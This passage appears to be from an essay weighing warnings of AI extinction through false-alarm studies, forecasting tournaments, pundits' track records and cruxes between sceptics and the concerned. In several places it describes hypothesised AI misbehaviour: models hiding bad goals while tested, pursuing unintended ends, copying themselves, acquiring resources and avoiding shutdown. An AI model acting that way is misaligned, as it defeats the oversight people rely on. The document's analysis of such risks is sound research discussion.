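Experts have been too confident about safety as well. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard was annoyed when he read about the speech in *The Times*, and by his own account thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street soon afterwards. A reactor ran in Chicago in 1942, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945.

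Rutherford was right that firing particles at atoms one by one uses far more energy than it releases. His mistake was to conclude that no method would work because no known method did. Critics who say that today's language models can't become superintelligent could be making the same mistake, even if they are right about language models. But Rutherford is only one case, remembered because he was wrong, and nobody keeps a list of the physicists who correctly dismissed an idea as moonshine.

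### How many alarms are false

A few well-known cases can't show how often warnings turn out to be true, so some researchers have tried to count. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment. The work began with *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). An alarm counted as false only if regulators had acted on it and later evidence showed with high confidence that the danger wasn't real. Four of the 88 met that definition.

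| Verdict | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| The critics ignored other risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Swine flu was one of the four. In January 1976 a new strain infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Experts believed that new strains always caused epidemics, that big epidemics came every eleven years, and that the worst strains returned after sixty or seventy years. The outbreak fitted all three theories. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and 40 million people were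 vaccinated before it became clear that no epidemic was coming. Some people died because of the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner nevertheless doubt that the decision was a mistake, given what scientists knew at the time.

The count of four depends heavily on the definition of a false alarm. Large studies have found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, so most people would call that scare a false alarm, but it doesn't count here because no government withdrew the vaccine. The same goes for the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms would raise the total to 15, but that would be too many because they include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure women.

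Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, thinks the study also called too many risks real, because it included cases where nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating an uncertain statistical association as a proven cause. The study's list of real risks does contain some odd entries, such as monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that American regulators class as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but are confident that the number of false alarms would stay small.

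The selection of cases is a bigger problem than the sorting. Hansen and Tickner searched for examples that someone had already called false alarms, and a few sources supplied most of them. If their verdicts are roughly right, the study is good evidence that people who compile lists of false alarms are often wrong. We can't use it to estimate what share of all warnings are false, because nobody listed all warnings. It also can't support the chapter's conclusion that false alarms are much rarer than ignored dangers, because the agency chose most of its other cases precisely because people had ignored the danger. In *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of the agency's first volume, Maynard similarly complained that we have no way of knowing how often regulators get things right.

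The sociologist Allan Mazur used a fairer sample. Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews his book of the same name, which follows up 31 public alarms about technology and health from 1948 to 1971. Another researcher had picked the alarms for a book published in 1977, when many were still in dispute, so their outcomes couldn't have guided his choice. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 false, or 42 per cent false, compared with under 5 per cent in the agency's study.

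Mazur also looked for early signs that separated the two groups. Warnings were more often valid when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution rather than from a government official or a campaign group. They were also more often valid when they appeared on their own rather than when the news was already full of other health scares. Hype from journalists or campaigners made no difference. But Rachel Carson's book on DDT and other pesticides had neither sign of a valid warning. She was a writer rather than a researcher at an institution, and her warning came soon after two other big scares.

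These findings are tentative because they rest on only 31 cases. Even if the cases were a random sample, the true share of valid warnings could easily be anywhere from 40 to 75 per cent, and the differences between kinds of source are based on even smaller groups. None of the 31 cases was a warning of human extinction.

### What separated the good warnings

The table compares some of the warnings by how sure people were and whether anyone could test the mechanism before the disaster was due.

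| Warning | Stated confidence | Could others test the mechanism? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Famine, 1968 | Certain | Partly; it assumed food could not keep up | Forecast failed; danger partly averted |
| *The Limits to Growth*, 1972 | "Most probable" if trends continued | Hardly, before the scenarios diverge | Undecided |
| Ozone, 1974 | Sure of the chemistry, unsure of the amount | Yes, in the laboratory and the atmosphere | Averted |
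| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Possible | Yes, by careful experiments | Mostly a false alarm |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Likely enough to vaccinate everyone | Only by waiting | False alarm |
| Year 2000 bug | From certain (some failures) to 70% (recession) | Yes for computers, no for the economy | Partly averted, partly unknown |
| Colliders, 1999 | Possible | Yes, from cosmic rays | False alarm |

Some testable warnings, such as those about gene cloning and colliders, mostly came to nothing. But tests let scientists find that out within a few years, while people are still arguing about *The Limits to Growth* after half a century. A better way to judge a new warning is by how its mechanism has done in tests so far. The chemistry behind the CFC warning held up in repeated tests, even as estimates of the damage rose and fell. The swine flu warning relied on supposed cycles in a handful of past epidemics,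 and Ehrlich's relied on extending population trends and assuming that farmers couldn't keep pace.

Ehrlich's forecast also failed because it didn't account for how people might respond. Molina and Rowland said what would happen if companies kept producing CFCs, which was something governments could change. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also makes a conditional prediction, but Yudkowsky and Soares are almost as certain as Ehrlich was, in their case that nothing less than a ban will work.

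Expertise was a less reliable guide. Ehrlich studied butterflies and was wrong about the food supply, which was outside his field, but Rutherford was wrong about his own subject. You also couldn't tell the good warnings from the bad ones by the sincerity or fame of the people who gave them.

The extinction argument meets these standards only in part. Researchers can test today's AI systems for unintended goals, but they can't test whether a superintelligence would defeat humanity. That last step is therefore closer to Yardeni's recession forecast than to the computer faults people could test for by setting a clock forward. No one can work out the probability of that step from seven cases that were chosen because they are famous and judged by people who know how they ended.

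## The forecasting records of the concerned and the sceptics

Someone who has often been right about a subject usually deserves more trust on it than someone who has often been wrong. Nobody has a record on human extinction. But the concerned, who put the risk of AI catastrophe this century high, and the sceptics, who put it low or near zero, have made smaller predictions, many of which have passed their deadlines. The largest collection of these predictions comes from the 2022 tournament in which superforecasters put the risk of extinction by AI at about an eighth of the AI experts' estimate.

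### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how it worked:

1. Each person forecast alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions online with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
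3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the two sides tried to persuade each other.
4. Each person gave a final forecast.

Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so the organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say. The table gives median answers, mostly from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion below it.

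| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The gap between the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates was largest for AI in percentage points. But the ratio was nearly the same for AI and nuclear war, with the experts' estimates about eight times as high for AI and seven times as high for nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others. Knowledge of AI is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

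Some of the difference between the experts and the superforecasters may come from who took part. About 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually willing to take strange dangers seriously.

The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower risk estimates than the rest. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) adds that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others would be. This could mean that the less worried participants had better judgement, but it could also arise because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Anyone with an unusual opinion will therefore find others harder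 to predict, even if the opinion is correct.

### The first 38 answers

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 were about benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI models can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
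| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but were more accurate only on AI. General optimism about technology could explain this pattern as easily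 as a good understanding of AI.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Before these results came out, Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone using the tournament's figures to prefer those of the superforecasters, because trained forecasters had done better than subject experts in earlier research. The superforecasters didn't do better in this tournament, which weakens that reason for preferring their estimate of 0.38 per cent to the experts' 3 per cent.

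Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or slow trends that continued. A rule that always predicts no change will do well on such questions until something big happens, so its success doesn't show that nothing big will happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, though still no better than extending the trend.

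The organisers wanted to know whether people who forecast the near future well are more or less worried about extinction, but they found no relationship. A weak relationship would have been hard to detect with only 38 questions, on topics from nuclear weapons to carbon capture. A bigger problem is that the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range questions. If two people expect the same things to happen by 2030, their records up to then can't show which of them is right about 2100.

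Karger and colleagues have a less flattering explanation of why the most worried participants made extreme forecasts only for the distant future. They think the pattern fits people who look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and who do so more freely when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. This may be true, but the pattern also fits someone who thinks that today's AI is fairly safe and that a superintelligence won't be. And a forecaster who puts the chance of extinction by 2100 close to zero risks even less embarrassment, because if she is wrong, nobody will be alive to point it out.

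### From an Olympiad to extinction

The experts gave the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent, so the result favours the experts by about 3.7 to 1. Suppose a reader had trusted the two groups equally and put the risk of extinction by AI at about 1.7 per cent, halfway between their forecasts. If she applied the full 3.7 to 1 ratio to their extinction forecasts, she would give the experts 79 per cent of the weight and raise her estimate to about 2.4 per cent.

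The four benchmark results aren't independent, because they all reflect rapid progress in language models. If they were, multiplying their ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 and raise her estimate to almost 3 per cent. However many benchmarks the experts got right, this method could never raise her estimate above 3 per cent, because she is only choosing between the two groups' figures.

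Even 2.4 per cent probably gives the medal too much weight. The medal is evidence about how quickly AI learns mathematics, and a group could predict that correctly and still be wrong about whether people can control a superintelligence. Paul Christiano put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at about 8 per cent, much the same as the experts did, but the chance of an AI takeover at about 20 per cent.

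After the medal, a superforecaster who said 0.38 per cent mainly because she didn't expect powerful AI this century should raise her estimate, but one who already expected powerful AI and thought people would keep control of it has little reason to.

The next set of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, because both groups expected that.

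### Too slow, with exceptions

Other forecasters have also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that in the first year of one project, scores on MATH and MMLU were far higher than forecasters had thought likely, and that AI experts had underestimated them too. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined 69 questions with clear answers from a set that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Overall, their forecasts were only slightly better than chance.

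More recent forecasts have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers in one survey with the results. Forecasters expected a score of 40 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model scored 40.7. They underestimated scores on tests of hacking (forecast 62 per cent, result 82) and computer use (forecast 60, result 72.6), and overestimated the score on a test of fixing software (forecast 88, result 80.9).

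Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews the previous 18 months and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd argued in 2025 that AI might reach human level by 2030, which might incline him to see progress as fast, but he also judges his own predictions to have been too slow.

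The leaders do much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks what it calls the loudest predictions about AI. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true on time. The failures include predictions by Amodei, Altman and Musk. The Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, which may explain part of the difference from Todd's verdict. Five predictions chosen for being loud are also a poor sample. Still, someone planning around a company leader's date should expect to wait longer.

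### Yudkowsky's early dates

Yudkowsky has been making predictions about technology and extinction since the 1990s. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) collected some of his failed predictions to persuade readers not to adopt Yudkowsky's p(doom) merely because it was his.

Two of Yudkowsky's early forecasts were wrong. In 1999, when he was about 20, he guessed that advanced nanotechnology, which would build machines atom by atom, would arrive no later than 2010. He thought it virtually certain that someone would deliberately misuse it, and hoped that superintelligence would come first. In 2001 he expected his own small institute to build an AI that would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

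In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement that had a few deep insights and built an AI able to rewrite its own code. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and accumulated knowledge. AI progress since then has needed enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's view better. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by writing it down one fact at a time, which now looks like a dead end.

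Yudkowsky has disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel thinks the early predictions still matter because Yudkowsky was then, as now, confidently forecasting near-term doom from a new technology when few others were. Garfinkel admits that he deliberately picked bad predictions, that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better, and that there is about an even chance he will want to correct something in his account. We can't use the account to work out how often Yudkowsky is wrong, but it does show that he can be very sure and mistaken, so there is good reason not to trust his 95 per cent estimate without checking the argument for it.

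Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have mostly made no big claims. Yudkowsky worried about AI long before most researchers did, and many of them have since moved towards his view. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but suggested that readers discount his confidence and still give his worldview a lot of weight. Garfinkel answered that having original ideas is different from giving good probabilities.

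Another researcher, Rohin Shah, pointed out in the same discussion that the probability can matter a lot. If doom from AI is 99.99 per cent likely, preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity is almost pointless, because AI would destroy humanity anyway in 9,999 cases out of 10,000. If doom is less than 50 per cent likely, preventing the pandemic keeps more than half its value. Ngo's argument is a good one for reading Yudkowsky, but someone deciding where to spend money also needs to know whether the probability is right.

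Yudkowsky's best-known forecasting success concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad. In late 2021 he and Christiano struggled to find something to bet on, because both expected near-term trends to continue. Yudkowsky thought life would go on much as usual until the world suddenly began to end, while Christiano expected change to speed up more smoothly. They settled on whether an AI would win gold at the Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16 per cent and Christiano gave it 8 per cent. They staked their reputations rather than money.

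In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This result favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by at least 2 to 1, which is about the weight Christiano had said beforehand that a win should carry. Christiano had given only a 4 per cent chance to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem, and neither system solved it. A single 2 to 1 result is some evidence for Yudkowsky, but he too had thought a gold medal less likely than not.

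### Radiologists, tables and walls

Hinton has been publicly wrong about a date too. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The Ledger marks this prediction as missed, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton later told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

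In his remark about radiologists, Hinton overlooked what they do besides reading scans. They also talk to patients and other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis, so a program that reads scans well doesn't replace them. Someone who expects a clever enough AI to take over the world should likewise explain how it would do the things a takeover requires besides thinking. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent leaves more room for this sort of error than his remark about radiologists did.

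Sceptics have made fewer dated predictions, but LeCun made an unusually clear prediction about what language models could never do. In a 2022 interview, he gave the example of an object on a table. Everyone knows that the object moves if you push the table, but he believed no text explains this, so even a future "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By 2023, OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly. LeCun may still be right, however, that language models won't reach human-level intelligence.

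Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 and three years before the Olympiad medals. His main complaint was that deep learning systems were unreliable, and they still make mistakes, but readers who took the title literally would have been badly surprised. His predictions for 2024 were more precise and more accurate. He expected several companies to match GPT-4, a price war, no reliable way to stop models making up false statements, and either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. Most of this came true, though OpenAI announced a much stronger reasoning model in the last weeks of the year. Marcus has also bet Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, that AI will be able to do fewer than eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027.

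Pinker admits that he underestimated language models. He also bet $400 against the astronomer Martin Rees, who had predicted that bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event beginning by the end of 2020. When the date passed, they couldn't settle the bet because it depended on whether COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory.

These few predictions can't show whether the concerned or the sceptics forecast better. People remember the worst ones, and each side has more reason to collect the other's mistakes than its own. A reader should also apply the same standard to vague successes and vague failures. Anyone who thinks Yudkowsky's early worry about AI was too vague to count as a success shouldn't count Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall as a failure.

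### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, the scenario whose ending Pinker found hard to believe. It contains figures that people could check, and only one of its two endings includes the biological attack of 2030. In an earlier scenario, written in 2021, Kokotajlo got many details wrong but correctly predicted American limits on exports of AI chips. Marcus called *AI 2027* a work of fiction, according to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, a Croatian summary of a Guardian report.

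AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. Progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which the team revised to about 75 per cent in July 2026. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. At 75 per cent of the predicted pace, something the scenario places at the end of 2027 would arrive in late 2028.

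This is a good result for such a specific forecast, though the authors graded themselves. They had said that 2027 was only the single most likely year for human-level AI, and that it would more likely than not arrive later. Many people missed this, and the authors added a note about it to the website in November 2025.

By January 2026 they had moved their dates later, expecting AI to program entirely on its own in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in about 2034. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, then moved their dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because new models could complete longer programming tasks than he had expected.

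The predictions graded so far come from the opening of the scenario, in which companies build better models and earn more money from them. The later events, in which the AI deceives its makers, covers the prairies in factories and releases a plague, can't be graded yet, so a sceptic could have agreed with nearly everything the scenario got right about 2025 and still thought its ending was fiction.

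### Two forecasters nobody could tell apart

Even a long record on ordinary questions may not show how well someone judges very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does too, except that G never goes below 1 per cent, even for an event with a one in a million chance.

To compare the two groups' forecasts, we need a scoring rule, a formula that grades a forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, so a 70 per cent forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. A forecaster who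 gives 0 per cent to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, which no later success can offset.

Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. They calculate that F and G would each have to answer about a hundred million questions for F to have a 95 per cent chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a forecaster's habit of overestimating tiny risks.

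Their numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions. A forecaster who predicts many near-certainties will score better than an equally good one who predicts many coin tosses, and G's habit worsens the score so little that luck in the questions hides the effect. In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions, so F and G get identical scores on every event with a probability above 1 per cent, and only rarer events affect the comparison.

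Suppose they both answer *n* questions about independent events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 per cent. F gains an average lead of *m* per question, and the gain varies with a standard deviation of *s*. After *n* questions, F's expected lead is *nm*, with a standard deviation of *s*√*n*. F has about a 95 per cent chance of being ahead once the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, so:

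*n* = (1.645 × *s* / *m*)²

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F's average lead per question (*m*) | 0.0025 | 0.000033 |
| Standard deviation (*s*) | 0.05 | 0.00058 |
| Shared questions needed, rare events only | about 1,100 | about 800 |
| Shared questions needed, events of every probability | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |
| Different questions for each (Narayanan and Kapoor) | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |

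A simple count shows why so few are enough. Over 1,100 rare events, G's forecasts imply that 11 will happen, while F's imply between five and six. If only five happen, G looks too gloomy, because a count that low would have about a 4 per cent chance if G were right. The formula assumes F's lead follows a bell curve, which is rough when so few events happen, so the exact numbers needed are somewhat higher, though still far below a hundred million.

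Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of her range, because the logarithmic score punishes underestimates so severely. They are more accurate in a footnote, which says that the score rewards her for reporting the average of her range. That average can be well above the figure she thinks most typical, but it is below the top of the range.

### What a long record could test

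A record of forecasts about rare events could therefore show whether someone habitually exaggerates small risks. The gap between the experts' 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is wide enough that even a hundred questions might help. Suppose the experts give a 3 per cent chance to each of a hundred independent events. If the true chance of each is 0.38 per cent, there is a 68 per cent chance that none will happen, compared with only 5 per cent if the experts are right. Testing much smaller probabilities takes more questions. It would take over 100,000 questions about events rarer than 1 in 10,000 to show that a forecaster who never goes below that figure is exaggerating.

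Overconfidence is easier to detect. If someone gives a 0.01 per cent chance to each of 300 independent events that really have a 1 per cent chance, at least one will almost certainly happen, though his forecasts imply only a 3 per cent chance of that. If he gives a 95 per cent chance to things that happen half the time, his overconfidence would show within a dozen questions. LeCun and Yudkowsky could each take such a test, but neither has published a long enough record of such forecasts to judge.

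A good forecasting record would still not settle whether someone can estimate the risk of extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, with no evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe her, because forecasting elections doesn't test what she knows about aliens. Questions about coups, earthquakes and epidemics would test how she handles small probabilities, but she could answer many of them by looking up how often such events happen, which she can't do for extinction by AI. Even if she had answered a thousand such questions well, her estimate would still depend on her judgement of whether people could control a superintelligence, which those questions hadn't tested.

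## What evidence could change either side's mind

Forecasting records can't show whether people could control a superintelligence, so the evidence has to come from AI systems themselves. Vermeer objected that nobody can test the assumptions behind an extinction forecast. Nobody would survive to learn the result if the only real test were the catastrophe itself.

### A test that nobody survives

Suppose an engineer warns that a new dam will burst when its reservoir is full. Filling the reservoir would settle the question but might drown everyone in the valley. People can safely check for earlier signs, though. If the dam is as weak as she thinks, water should seep through it and the wall should shift slightly while the reservoir is half full. If neither has happened by the time it is 80 per cent full, she should worry less. A villager who says a river god will break the dam on a day of its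 choosing also predicts that the dam will fail, but no instrument reading could be evidence against his prediction.

The extinction argument mostly resembles the engineer's warning. It implies that AI systems will learn to do AI research, that training will give them goals their makers didn't intend, and that they will resist correction. People can look for all of these in systems too weak to kill everyone. Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but that question matters much less if the earlier predictions are wrong.

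The argument about deception can become impossible to disprove. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI would behave well if it knew people were testing it, whatever its goals were. If bad behaviour shows that AI is dangerous and good behaviour shows that it is hiding something, no test result can count as evidence of safety.

If catching an AI model misbehaving would raise someone's estimate of the risk, catching nothing must lower it. By the rules of probability, her present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. Suppose she puts the risk at 20 per cent. She thinks testers have a one in ten chance of catching the model misbehaving, and she would raise her estimate to 38 per cent if they did. If they catch nothing, she has to lower it to 18 per cent. The drop is small because she thinks the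 test is weak. She could learn more from a test that the model can't tell apart from real work.

Sceptics can also stop testing their view, for example by crediting good engineering whenever a model behaves well and blaming careless engineers whenever one doesn't.

### What each view rules out

Each side's view makes some observations surprising, and these are the ones to look for.

| | Surprising if the concerned are right | Surprising if the sceptics are right |
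| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress | AI stops improving at about human level | AI runs its own research and improves faster and faster |
| Goals | Ordinary training keeps giving more capable systems the goals their makers intended | Systems pursue ends that nobody gave them, and do so more often as they become more capable |
| Control | For decades, people can still switch off systems far more capable than themselves | Systems copy themselves, obtain money or computers, and avoid shutdown |
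| Response | Governments and companies stop dangerous projects in time | Serious accidents keep happening and nobody responds effectively |

Few people would be surprised by everything in their column. For example, a sceptic may expect AI to become extremely capable and still think people will control it, so rapid progress alone wouldn't count against her view.

People with extreme estimates also have to expect that they will probably keep them. To be consistent, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can give at most a 10 per cent chance that new evidence will raise her estimate to 1 per cent or more. Someone at 95 per cent can give at most a 10 per cent chance that it will lower their estimate to 50 per cent or less. Asking them which unlikely event would change their minds is therefore more useful than asking whether they expect to change them.

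### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people on both sides to look for such events together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree in advance on what evidence should change each of their views. The same team published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

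The 11 sceptics had all taken part in the 2022 tournament, and nine were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended or approved many of them. Over eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair summarised each other's views and proposed cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. Most of these questions would have answers by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

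Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The concerned participants' median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

Even the fall in the concerned group's estimates had little to do with the sceptics. Six of the concerned lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of the public and political reaction to GPT-4, which had just come out. One of these three went from 60 to 30 per cent.

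Misunderstanding doesn't explain why the two sides failed to converge. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, the sceptics and the concerned gave similar lists. The two groups also disagreed about disasters short of extinction. The concerned group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years was 32 per cent, while the sceptics' was 1 per cent.

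Adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't reliably change minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run studies together. The participants in the AI project could only talk, so they learned a lot about each other's reasoning but very little new about AI.

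### How much an answer is worth

A good crux is a question whose answer is uncertain and would change someone's estimate a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a numerical example for each side.

| | Concerned | Sceptic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate of the risk now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the event happens | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |

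The event would be good news in the concerned person's case, perhaps a breakthrough in alignment, and bad news in the sceptic's. Both sets of figures fit the rule about averages: 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 is 25 for the concerned person, and 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 is about 1 for the sceptic.

To compare questions, Rosenberg and colleagues work out how much of a person's uncertainty the answer would remove. The uncertainty about an event with probability *p* is its entropy:

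*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

This measure of uncertainty is zero when someone is certain and highest when they think the chances are even. Using natural logarithms, the concerned person's uncertainty is 0.562 now. It would be 0.232 if the event happened and 0.608 if it didn't, which averages 0.533 when weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. She therefore expects that learning whether the event happened would reduce her uncertainty by 0.029, or about 5 per cent. The same calculation gives about 9 per cent for the sceptic. Knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would remove all of their uncertainty.

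These examples are typical of the project's best questions. The most useful question for the median concerned participant was worth 5.3 per cent of what the oracle could tell them, and for the median sceptic 9.5 per cent. But the best question varied from person to person, and both sides can learn from the same question without moving closer together.

### Blake and Yael

The question that did most to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of two participants, given the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, whose disagreement on this question was typical.

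| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate of the risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate after such a finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate without one | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Combining their forecasts gives a 22 per cent chance of such a finding. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that Blake and Yael should expect the gap to shrink from 22.7 to 21.48 points, which removes about 5 per cent of their disagreement. (A plain weighted average of the two possible gaps is about 21.7. The team measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which probably explains the difference.)

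A dangerous finding would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael's estimate would rise by almost eight points and Blake's would hardly change. Their estimates would move closer only if nobody found anything, and only because Yael's would fall.

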